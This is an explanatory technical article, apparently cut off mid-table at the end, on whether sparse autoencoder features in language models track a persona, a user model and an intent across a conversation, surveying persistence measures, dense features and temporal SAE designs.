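# Sparse autoencoder features for persona, user model and intent across a conversation

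## What it would mean for a feature to track a conversation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a famous bridge or a bug in code. Researchers use SAEs to see what a model represents. They usually train SAEs on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This suits features like these, but it is less clear that it suits conversations, because much of what matters in a conversation holds for many messages, and a single feature may not stay active that long.

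In a short example chat, the developer first instructs the model to answer as a gruff old sailor. The user writes that she has just finished a night shift on the ward and that her landlord has raised her rent again, and she asks how much notice a tenant usually has to give. The model answers in character. She then asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit over a worn carpet, and after that how much it costs to hire a small van for a day.

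The sailor is the model's persona, the character it speaks as. Without the instruction it would speak as the Assistant, the default persona that post-training gives a chat model. The user model is whatever the language model represents internally about the person it is talking to, here perhaps that she works in a hospital, rents her home and is tired. Her intent is to move out. She never says so, and it is not the same as what she asks in any one message, such as the price of a van in the latest one. These three can change separately. If she writes that the sailor act annoys her, the model should drop the persona without changing the other two. If she decides to stay and fight the increase, only her intent has changed.

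### What the model has to work with

The model receives all this as one continuous text. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like all causal language models, continue a sequence of tokens. Special marker tokens show where each message, or turn, begins and ends. In the format described in Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, one marker opens a turn, another closes it, and a label identifies the speaker as user or model. A plain chat model has no memory for storing a persona beyond this text and the activations computed from it.

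For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. *Talking Heads* traced how some layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of this vector and later layers read them out. Information passes between tokens through attention. At each layer, a token's vector produces a query, while every earlier token's vector produces a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that value the model adds to the current token's vector. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the tokens in the van question can draw on those about the night shift, but not the reverse.

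An SAE takes the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ at token $t$. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$,

$$f_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}^{(t)} + b_i\right),$$

and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ in proportion to those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i^{(t)}\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

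ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training minimises the squared error between $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}$ plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i^{(t)}\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, which favours having few active features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs this way on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active per token. Other designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) allowed an average of 20 active features per token out of 16,384.

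Both equations use only quantities at token $t$. Attention has already mixed some of the earlier context into $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$, but the SAE has no access to which features were active at token $t-1$. If a feature stays active through a whole turn, that is because the model put the same signal into the vector at each token.

### What probes and steering can show

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a label. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) had versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, write replies of up to 512 tokens to emotional messages, then used a probe to predict the user's original emotion from the activations at single tokens of the reply. The signal faded with distance, much sooner for positive emotions than for negative ones. So something about the user's mood can be read from the activations well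 after the user's message ends. But a probe may combine every dimension of the activation vector, and it could be detecting the sympathetic wording of the reply. A good score therefore doesn't show that a single feature tracks the mood from token to token, or that the model uses that information.

Steering tests whether the model uses a feature. The experimenter adds a direction to the activations, subtracts it, or clamps a feature at a chosen value, then observes how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues had a feature that fired on bugs in code, which by itself showed only that bugs activated it. When they clamped it high on a program with no bug, the model produced a false error message. They also clamped it far below zero on a faulty program, and the model predicted the output the program would have given without the fault.

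One weakness of steering is that the experimenter chooses the strength. The same group raised a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value before the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows what the direction can do, but less about what it does at its normal strength. Ablation, which removes a direction and leaves the rest unchanged, is often a better test of whether the model relies on it.

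### Three ways a state can last

Suppose the sailor's voice holds up for forty turns. At least three different mechanisms could produce that.

The simplest mechanism is rereading. The instruction to talk like a sailor stays in the context, so attention can go back to it whenever the next word depends on it, and the model doesn't need to store anything in between. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this in a task about boxes. The text lists what seven boxes contain, describes objects being put in, taken out and moved, and then asks about one box. If the model updated a running inventory, a probe on the last token before the answer should recover the location of every object. For objects the text had mentioned, such probes stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B (chance was about 12%). Probes that tested only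 whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90% (chance was 50%). The model seems to collect the information it needs once the text makes clear which box the question is about.

It is uncertain how far that carries over to chat. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models could skip the inventory because the text names every object explicitly. In the sample chat, nobody mentions the plan to move out, so the model has to infer it at some token before it can use it.

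In fetching, the model works something out once, stores the result at a few positions, and retrieves it later through attention. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports this in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small models. The models stored a passage's sentiment at commas, full stops and neutral nouns, and retrieved it from there at later tokens. On a set of film reviews, ablating the sentiment direction everywhere reduced above-chance accuracy by 76%, and ablating it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%.

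*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) works out the retrieval in more detail. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. The model first marks characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. It then places one copy of a mark beside the stored information, as an address, and another at the later token where the information is used, as a pointer. The pointer becomes the query, the address becomes the key, and attention brings the information to the later token.

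The evidence comes from taking the vector at the last token of a second story, with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, and putting it into a run on the first. Doing this after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct changed the answer from coffee to tea, the second story's drink. Doing it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, the other drink in the *first* story. So at those layers, the last token held a reference to a place in the text and not yet a drink. An SAE applied to that token there would presumably find no drink feature, even though the model names the right drink a few layers later.

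The remaining possibility is restating, in which the model represents the state anew at every token, so that the residual stream carries "sailor" even at the commas. Only restating produces a continuously active feature. Consistent behaviour therefore doesn't prove that such a feature exists, since rereading and fetching would also keep the model talking like a sailor.

When a persona affects the choice of the next word, its influence must be present at that token, but the model need not represent the persona itself there. For a sailor persona, a raised probability for "aye" would be enough. That influence also need not appear at the layer where the SAE is applied, or at the many tokens where a sailor and an accountant would write the same word.

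The most direct search for a restated state mostly failed to find one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions (not SAE features) for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging its activations over stories about each emotion. The directions responded to whichever emotion was relevant to the current phrase or the next few words, not to a character's standing mood. To look for the standing mood, the researchers wrote dialogues that establish a character's emotion at the start and then have the character hide it or talk about something else. They trained a 15-way classifier on these dialogues, and its accuracy on held-out ones ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing.

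Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data, rather than the lasting emotional state that this result alone would suggest. When they ran it over ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotion in them. If a lasting state exists, they suggest, the model either encodes it nonlinearly or stores it in the keys and values of earlier tokens and fetches it through attention.

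Emotions in one model are limited evidence for a general conclusion, especially since moods change more often than personas do. Even in this case, the mechanisms aren't cleanly separated. Two versions of a user's message said that a marriage had been going either well or badly, then continued in identical words about a party. The late layers kept a small difference in the "happy" direction through the shared words, and the difference grew sharply at the token just before the reply. A real model probably mixes all three mechanisms.

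### The language-flag argument

Even where the model does represent something anew at every token, an ordinary SAE may fail to show it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued this using the example of a flag for the language of a text. An English passage is in English at every token, and text doesn't switch at random between English and Chinese from one word to the next, so after the first sentence, later tokens add almost no information about the language. A per-token SAE can't take advantage of this. It has to encode "English" again at each position, so over a 500-token passage it incurs the sparsity penalty 500 times (or, if the number of active features is fixed, uses one of its 20 slots each time).

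Training may favour local features over broad ones because local ones incur a smaller penalty. Or the SAE may learn the broad feature but activate it only where the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty, so that a property of the whole passage seems to come and go at arbitrary words. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, Anthropic, 2026) reports a pattern of this sort, in which features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions across a context.

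nostalgebraist's remedy was an SAE that can look back. It would raise the flag once, where the language first becomes clear, and treat it as still raised until the text switches to Cantonese. The features would then record changes, much as a programmer's diff lists only the lines that differ. He also saw the danger, which is that an autoencoder with its own access to earlier tokens might start to do opaque computation across positions and itself need interpreting. The designs that researchers have since built are more modest: some give features a memory or reward them for changing slowly, and others average the activations over a whole turn before encoding.

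So a feature may flicker for several reasons. The model may express the state only now and then, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to do with emotions, or the sparsity penalty may have trained the SAE to leave the feature off on some tokens where the state is present. A more specific feature can also replace it on some tokens. For example, a feature for words beginning with L may not fire on "lions" because a lion feature already represents the L. One way to tell these cases apart is to measure the signal along the feature's direction, whether or not the feature fires. Luo and colleagues did this for ordinary SAEs and found that the signal often continues after the feature stops firing.

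### Four tests

To count as tracking a persona, a user model or an intent, a feature should pass four tests.

1. It stays active across turns, including stretches where the state has no bearing on the words. Activity alone is a weak sign, though. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied the many SAE features that fire very frequently, and a feature that is on in every chat carries no information about this one. The comparison has to be with chats that have no sailor in them. Turn boundaries are another hazard. Sofroniew's group found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other party, with neither set tied to the user or the Assistant as such. A "speaker is sad" feature would describe the user in one turn and the model's character in the next.

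2. It follows the state and not the wording. Templeton's bug feature is a good pattern for this check: it fired on faulty code in Python, C and Scheme, and it ignored spelling mistakes in English prose. A sailor feature should stay on while the sailor explains deposit law in dry terms, and stay off while the plain Assistant translates a page of *Moby-Dick*.

3. It changes when the state changes. After the user tells the model to drop the act, the feature should fall, even though the sailor's earlier answers are still sitting in the context. One that stays up is tracking the presence of a sailor somewhere in the transcript. It also shouldn't fall merely because the subject has moved from carpets to vans.

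4. Steering it changes behaviour accordingly. Turning up a "planning to move out" feature should make the model more likely to mention, say, redirecting the post, and a random direction of the same size should not.

A direction can pass the steering test and still fail on persistence. The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the clearest example. Sofroniew's group had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. These effects on behaviour are large, but the directions showed no sign of staying active for as long as a character's mood would last.

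## How long ordinary features stay active

A per-token SAE encodes each token separately, so researchers measure persistence by running the SAE over a long text and comparing feature activations across tokens. Counting how many tokens in a row a feature fires on, the most obvious method, can underestimate persistence because a feature can switch on and off while the underlying signal barely changes.

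Luo and colleagues therefore measured the signal itself. For feature $j$ at token $t$ they take the projection $p_j^{(t)} = \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}^{(t)}$, where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. Their *empirical persistence* at a lag of $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]} .$$

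$\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]$ is the average projection over all tokens in the test documents. The condition $f_j^{(t)} > 0$ restricts an average to tokens $t$ where the feature fires. The denominator is how far the projection rises above its average when the feature fires, and the numerator is how far above average it still is $\tau$ tokens later. A ratio of 1 means the whole rise remains, and 0 means the projection is back to average.

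An invented feature for hospital work fires when the user in the sample chat mentions her night shift on the ward. Suppose its average projection is 2 over all text and 10 at the tokens where it fires, falling to 8 one token later and to 4 after 64 tokens. Then $R_j(1) = (8-2)/(10-2) = 0.75$ and $R_j(64) = (4-2)/(10-2) = 0.25$.

That 0.25 could mean that the signal falls to a quarter of its initial rise every time, or that it stays fully raised in a quarter of cases and vanishes in the rest. Only the second pattern would look like a state that holds until something ends it. The projection can also pick up other features with overlapping directions, so a later mention of medicine might keep the "hospital work" signal up without any reference to the user's job.

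### Natural and shuffled documents

Luo and colleagues computed $R_j(\tau)$ for two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, on documents from the Pile, a large English corpus of papers, web pages, books, code and online discussions. They used two kinds of per-token SAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features varies between tokens. Matryoshka trains a small dictionary nested inside a larger one, which encourages the small one to learn general features. Neither kind's training rewards consistency over time.

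The documents were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the lags ranged from 1 to 512 tokens. The analysis included only features that fired at least 256 times and had at least 64 usable firings at every lag.

For comparison, the researchers built shuffled documents by joining sentences so that no two adjacent ones came from the same source. Each sentence makes sense on its own but doesn't continue the one before it. If a feature's signal lasts only as long as a phrase or sentence, it should decay about equally fast in shuffled and unshuffled documents.

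Persistence decayed much more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. The median was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens in natural documents, but it reached roughly zero well before that in shuffled ones. Luo and colleagues fitted the decay with a power law in the lag, $\tau^{-\beta}$, and found $\beta \approx 0.32$ for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled text. On the fitted curves, each time the lag doubles, persistence falls to about 80% of its previous value in natural text and to a little over half in shuffled text. By lag 512, it is about 14% of its lag-1 value in natural text and less than 0.5% in shuffled text.

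In shuffled text, the signal decays quickly even though the earlier sentences are still in the context, so the model doesn't simply keep old signals active. A feature for a persona or an intent would need to decay in the same way when the user changes her mind.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal persists beyond the tokens that activate the feature. $R_j(\tau)$ alone doesn't quite establish this, because its average includes later tokens where the feature fires again. A document about mortgages keeps mentioning mortgages, and each mention could renew the signal. The shuffled control removes that repetition along with everything else that connects the sentences, so a difference from the control could reflect either a state the model maintains or repeated mentions in the text. A stricter test would average only over later tokens where the feature is off and the text doesn't mention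 the feature's subject.

### What earlier activations add

Their other experiment asks whether knowing which features were active $\tau$ tokens ago helps to rebuild the current activation. They took the SAE's ordinary reconstruction and added a correction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\mathrm{ctx}}^{(t)} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)} + \sum_i w_{\tau,i}\, f_i^{(t-\tau)}\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each feature gets one weight $w_{\tau,i}$ per lag and can contribute only along its own direction. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 documents, then measured how much of the SAE's squared error the correction removed on 100 others. As a control, they fitted the same correction using activations from shuffled documents, but the target was still the activations from the natural documents.

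In Pythia-160M, activations from one token earlier removed 0.89% of the remaining error for BatchTopK and 0.61% for Matryoshka. At a lag of 32 tokens, the figures were 0.22% and 0.13%. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was about 0.40% at a lag of one token and 0.02% at 16. Activations from shuffled documents never reduced the error.

These gains are tiny, but the test is narrow. It detects only what the SAE missed, so a feature that fires correctly at every token contributes nothing to the gain. The gain therefore bears on the flicker problem from the language-flag argument, in which the signal is present but the SAE leaves the feature off. By this measure, the SAE does miss some signal, mostly within a few dozen tokens. A single fixed weight per feature is also crude, because it adds the same proportion of the old activation whether the subject has continued or just ended.

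The fitted weights differed between features. At a lag of one token, 76% to 91% of them were positive, depending on the model and SAE, with means of 0.068 to 0.091. With a weight of 0.07, a feature that fired at strength 10 on the previous token adds 0.7 along its direction at the current token. Features without a positive weight showed no such carry-over. Luo and colleagues took this variation as a reason to build an SAE that learns a separate decay rate for each feature.

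### The assumption of independence

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that ordinary SAEs are badly matched to signals that last. Their argument treats SAE training as a problem in probability. Minimising the squared error plus the sparsity penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable feature strengths given the activations. The squared error corresponds to how well the features explain the activations, and the penalty corresponds to a prior, meaning how probable a set of strengths is before one looks at the data. Because the penalty for a text of $T$ tokens is a sum over those tokens, the prior is a product over them:

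$$P\left(\mathbf{f}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathbf{f}^{(T)}\right) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda\,\Omega\left(\mathbf{f}^{(t)}\right)\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{f}^{(t)}$ is the list of feature strengths at token $t$, and $\Omega$ is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Because this prior factors across tokens, the feature strengths at each token are independent draws, so an "English" feature being on at token 99 makes it no more likely to be on at token 100. This is nostalgebraist's flag argument in mathematical form.

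The same prior implies that the number of active features follows one distribution throughout the text, so token 500 should have about as many as token 5. To test this, Lubana and colleagues ran Pile text through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B and estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations at each position. This is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary, which they use as a stand-in for the number of concepts needed to describe them. It rose steadily along the text but stayed nearly flat in an artificial signal whose statistics don't depend on position.

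Nearby activations were also far from independent, and the strength of their correlation depended on their position in the text. Up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation lay within the space spanned by the activations of the preceding 500 tokens. Some overlap would occur by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, a randomly oriented vector would have about 22% of its squared length in the space spanned by 500 others. The measured overlap is well above that, but we can't tell from it whether the shared part is topic, style, format or something with no simple name.

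A rising dimension combined with a fixed number of active features may itself cause flicker. Lubana and colleagues assume that the activations lie on a smooth surface and that the SAE reconstructs them well. They prove that if the surface has at least as many dimensions at some point as the SAE has active features, then some activations arbitrarily close to that point have different sets of active features. So a tiny change in the underlying state between tokens can swap one feature for another. If dimension keeps rising, the flicker would get worse later in a text, making it harder to follow one feature through a long chat.

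They also measured how much of the slow part of the signal SAEs capture. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into slow and fast oscillations, to divide Gemma-2-2B's activations on short stories into slow and fast parts of equal energy. They then compared each part with the SAE's feature strengths using CKA, which measures how closely the similarities between tokens in one representation match those in another. BatchTopK scored 0.35 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part, and two other standard SAEs scored almost the same. The slow half of their own attention-based design scored 0.75 with the slow part, so it is possible to capture more of the slow signal than standard SAEs do.

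Lubana and colleagues found similar evidence in stories. They had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events, then compared the feature strengths of pairs of tokens. With standard SAEs, two tokens from the same event generally had low similarity. Grouping a story's tokens by their features mostly put instances of the same word together, so one "and" was grouped with other "and"s from elsewhere in the story.

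This evidence shows only a tendency, though "assume independence" may suggest something stronger. An SAE's prior affects what it learns, but so do the activations, and a score of 0.35 with the slow part is above zero. A feature can still stay on for 500 tokens if turning it on reduces the error enough at each token, even though training doesn't reward consistency. Luo and colleagues' finding that ordinary features persist across a document is compatible with this.

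Luo and colleagues also point out that a correlation between whole activation vectors adds up the contributions of every feature, so two texts can show the same correlation even though different features produce it. The 80% figure therefore can't show whether any single feature lasts. Testing that requires a measure like $R_j(\tau)$.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

A feature that tracks the Assistant should be active throughout every ordinary reply, which makes it hard to distinguish from a feature that is active for reasons unrelated to any persona. Many SAEs contain *dense* features, which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers have long suspected that these features are an accident of training, and some have added a training penalty to get rid of them.

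Sun and colleagues tested the suspicion on an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as usual. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations. Many come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so the SAE uses two features to represent the two directions along one line.

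Looking at a set of published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they identified six kinds, counting a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens:

| Kind of dense feature | What it follows |
|---|---|
| Position | How far the token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The idea that is currently active in this particular text |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next word; some influence how certain the model's prediction is |
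| Alphabet | Whether the next token is likely to begin with a certain letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal-component | The direction along which the activations vary most |

None of these is a persona or a user model, but the list is incomplete because Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense features they found. They suspect that some of the unexplained features are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

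The context-binding features come closest to a conversational state. They occur in pairs in the middle layers and stay active for long stretches of text, and when the topic changes, activity often switches from one member of the pair to the other. But their meaning depends on the text. In layer 12, for example, one feature was active on facts about a casino in one document and on healthcare in another, while its partner was active on the search for a buyer and on a press conference.

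To test whether the model uses these features, Sun and colleagues gave it at least 400 tokens of text and steered its continuation towards one member of a pair or the other. A second language model judged which member's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For several pairs, when steering changed the verdict, it did so in the intended direction more than three-quarters of the time. The judge found the comparison unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

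So these features may work like a slot that holds whatever the current text is about. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each may instead have one general meaning that nobody has managed to put into words. If they are slots, a feature could mean "sailor" and affect the replies throughout one chat, then mean something else in the next. An automatic description based on its strongest activations across many chats would probably be too vague to be useful.

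Many persona features may be discarded before anyone studies them, because researchers commonly filter out SAE features that fire too often. Suppose a researcher drops every feature active on more than 20% of tokens. In an invented set of 100 equally long chats, the model plays a sailor in three and the Assistant, its default persona, in 97, and it writes half the tokens in each chat. A sailor feature that is active throughout the sailor's replies fires on 1.5% of all tokens, so the filter keeps it. An Assistant feature that is active throughout the Assistant's replies fires on 48.5%, so the filter drops it. If the set contained only sailor chats, the sailor feature would fire on 50% of tokens and be dropped too.

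Density alone also can't separate a state from a scattered pattern. Imagine one feature that fires on a random tenth of the tokens in every chat, and another that is on at every token of one chat in ten. Both have a density of 10%. The persistence measure does separate them. If the projection takes just one value when a feature is on and another when it's off, the formula reduces to

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{P_\tau - q}{1 - q},$$

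where $q$ is the density and $P_\tau$ is the chance that the feature is on $\tau$ tokens after a token where it was on. For the scattered feature $P_\tau$ is 0.1, which gives $R_j(\tau) = 0$. For the other it is 1 within a chat, which gives $R_j(\tau) = 1$.

The formula is undefined for a feature that is on everywhere, because $q$ is then 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Luo and colleagues exclude features whose signal when firing is barely above its average. They mention this as a problem with features that rarely fire, but the rule would also exclude an Assistant feature in a set of chats where the model is always the Assistant. Finding that feature requires text in which the Assistant is absent.

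### From documents to chats

The longest lag Luo and colleagues tested was 512 tokens, which may cover only a few turns of a chat. A chat with forty turns of 100 tokens each is 4,000 tokens long. The correction experiment extended only to 32 tokens. The models also lacked the post-training that creates the Assistant persona, so these experiments could have found features for topics or styles but not for that persona.

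More text wouldn't be enough, because chats alternate between speakers. Suppose a sailor feature is on throughout the model's turns and off throughout the user's, and every turn is exactly 100 tokens long. At a lag of 100 tokens, the later token always falls in the other speaker's turn, so with $q = 0.5$ and $P_{100} = 0$, $R_j(100)$ is $-1$. At a lag of 200 tokens, it is 1. Real turns vary in length, so a single lag would mix pairs from the same speaker with pairs from different speakers, and a perfectly stable persona might score close to zero. Counting the lag in turns, and comparing the model's turns only with its other turns, would avoid this.

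The shuffled control would also need to change. Joining sentences from different documents changes the topic, the style and the author's purpose at the same time. To isolate persona, one could join turns from different chats about tenancy law, so that the topic stays the same while the persona changes from the sailor to the Assistant. A feature whose signal continues across the join is tracking the topic rather than the persona.

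## Sparse autoencoders that learn slow features

Ordinary SAE training doesn't reward a feature for staying active from one token to the next. Three groups have tried to change this. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training loss, Lubana and colleagues let the autoencoder look at earlier tokens, and Luo and colleagues give each feature its own memory. All three groups trained on activations from the Pile, so they looked for slow features in documents rather than chats.

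Two of these designs appeared under the name "Temporal SAE". Luo and colleagues keep that name for the design with the extra loss term and call the one that uses earlier context TFA, for Temporal Feature Analysis.

### A loss that compares neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues assume that some of what shapes a word, such as the topic or the speaker's intent, stays nearly constant through a passage, while grammar and word choice vary from token to token. They therefore reserve 20% of a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the slowly changing part and call these features high-level. Their SAE differs from an ordinary one only in its training, and when it runs, the encoder still processes each token separately.

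The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}_{\mathrm{high}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}_{\mathrm{all}}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} .$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\mathrm{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the reconstruction from the whole dictionary. The features are nested as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training pushes the high-level features to reconstruct as much as possible on their own, and the other 80% of the features reconstruct what is left.

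The new part is the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$. Each training batch contains pairs of adjacent tokens from $N$ different texts. If $\mathbf{z}_n^{(t)}$ is the list of high-level feature strengths at token $t$ of text $n$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\left(\mathbf{z}_n^{(t)}, \mathbf{z}_n^{(t-1)}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp s\left(\mathbf{z}_n^{(t)}, \mathbf{z}_m^{(t-1)}\right)} + (\text{the same with the two tokens' roles exchanged}).$$

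The function $s$ is cosine similarity. It is 1 when two tokens have the same features active in the same proportions and 0 when they have no active feature in common. The loss falls when a token resembles the one before it and rises when the token resembles tokens from other texts.

The comparison with other texts rules out a trivial solution in which the high-level features never change. In a batch of two texts, each logarithm contributes about 0.31 if every token matches its neighbour perfectly and shares no features with the other text, but 0.69 if all four tokens have identical features.

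This can make a feature for the Assistant harder to find. If every text in the batch were a chat with the Assistant, a feature that stayed on throughout all of them would make the texts resemble one another, so the loss would discourage it. The loss would discourage a sailor feature less, since most chats have no sailor in them.

The loss also compares only adjacent tokens. Bhalla and colleagues tried a variant on Pythia-160M that pairs each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens earlier. They trained probes on five features at a time. Accuracy at identifying which exam question a token came from rose by 0.11, accuracy on its part of speech fell by 0.10, and accuracy on the question's subject hardly changed. Another variant replaced the contrastive loss with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbours. This lowered accuracy on subject by 0.07 and on question by 0.10,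 so the comparison with other texts seems to help.

### Splitting activations into a predicted and a new part

TFA assumes that part of each activation follows from the context and the rest is new at that token. With $\mathbf{D}$ for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}_{\mathrm{pred}}^{(t)} + \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}_{\mathrm{new}}^{(t)} .$$

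The autoencoder has an attention layer of its own, separate from those of the language model. This layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of the past, which gives the predicted strengths $\mathbf{z}_{\mathrm{pred}}$. The autoencoder subtracts that prediction from the activation, and an ordinary sparse encoder processes the remainder:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\mathrm{new}}^{(t)} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{D}^{\top}\left(\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}_{\mathrm{pred}}^{(t)}\right)\right),$$

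where $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest entries. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{x}^{(t)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}\|^2 + \gamma\,\Omega(\mathbf{z}_{\mathrm{new}}^{(t)})$, with $\Omega$ the sparsity penalty and $\gamma$ its weight. Because the penalty applies only to the new part, a signal that continues from earlier tokens costs nothing. That removes the repeated charge in nostalgebraist's language-flag argument.

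On web text, TFA explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predicted part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by vector length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 66%. A plausible reason is that much of the predicted part is nearly the same at every token, which adds length without accounting for differences between tokens.

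The split separates slow from fast. The predicted part matches the slow half of the activations much better than ordinary SAEs do, and its similarity to the fast half was only 0.18. The new part had a similarity of 0.75 to the fast half and 0.19 to the slow half. In the GPT-5 stories, the predicted strengths were similar for tokens in the same event and dissimilar for tokens in different events.

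Lubana and colleagues also tested sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. They compared these with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The predicted part related the subject to the verb in nearly the same way in both versions, while ordinary SAE features shifted a lot. So the predicted part seems to carry information across a few words as well as across an event in a story.

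The predicted part isn't sparse, which is a problem for anyone who wants a readable, lasting feature. When Luo and colleagues trained a TFA on Gemma-2-2B, it had nearly 3,700 non-zero entries per token. Its 20 largest entries explained 29% of the variance, compared with 72% for the 20 largest of a BatchTopK SAE, and all its entries together explained only 62%. The TFA may have needed longer training, since its attention layer adds about a billion parameters and they trained it on about half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues used. Either way, it would be hard to pick out the entries that stand for the sailor from thousands of active ones.

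### A memory for each feature

Persistent SAEs, the design of Luo and colleagues, keep a sparse per-token encoder and add a running average. At each token the encoder computes strengths $a_j^{(t)}$, about 20 of them non-zero. Each feature also has a state $h_j$, which starts at zero and follows the rule

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} .$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the states instead of the per-token strengths. Each feature has its own coefficient $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 (unrelated to the penalty weight $\lambda$ in the earlier equations), which is trained with the other parameters. Training raises $\lambda_j$ if carrying the old state forward helps to rebuild later activations, and lowers it if the old state is usually out of date. The slow features therefore don't have to be chosen in advance, whereas Bhalla and colleagues reserve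 a group for them.

A feature for hospital work with $\lambda_j = 0.9$ might fire once, at strength 10, when the user mentions her night shift. Its state rises to 1, then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Because of the factor $1-\lambda_j$, steady firing at 10 brings the state to 10 and no higher. The drawback is that a single firing changes the state less when the feature is slower.

After $k$ tokens without firing, a state has $\lambda_j^k$ of its value left, so it halves every $\ln 2 / (-\ln \lambda_j)$ tokens. The table applies this to some values of $\lambda_j$ from the experiments.

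| $\lambda_j$ | Where the value comes from | Tokens to halve | Left after 10 tokens | Left after 100 tokens | Rise from one firing at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
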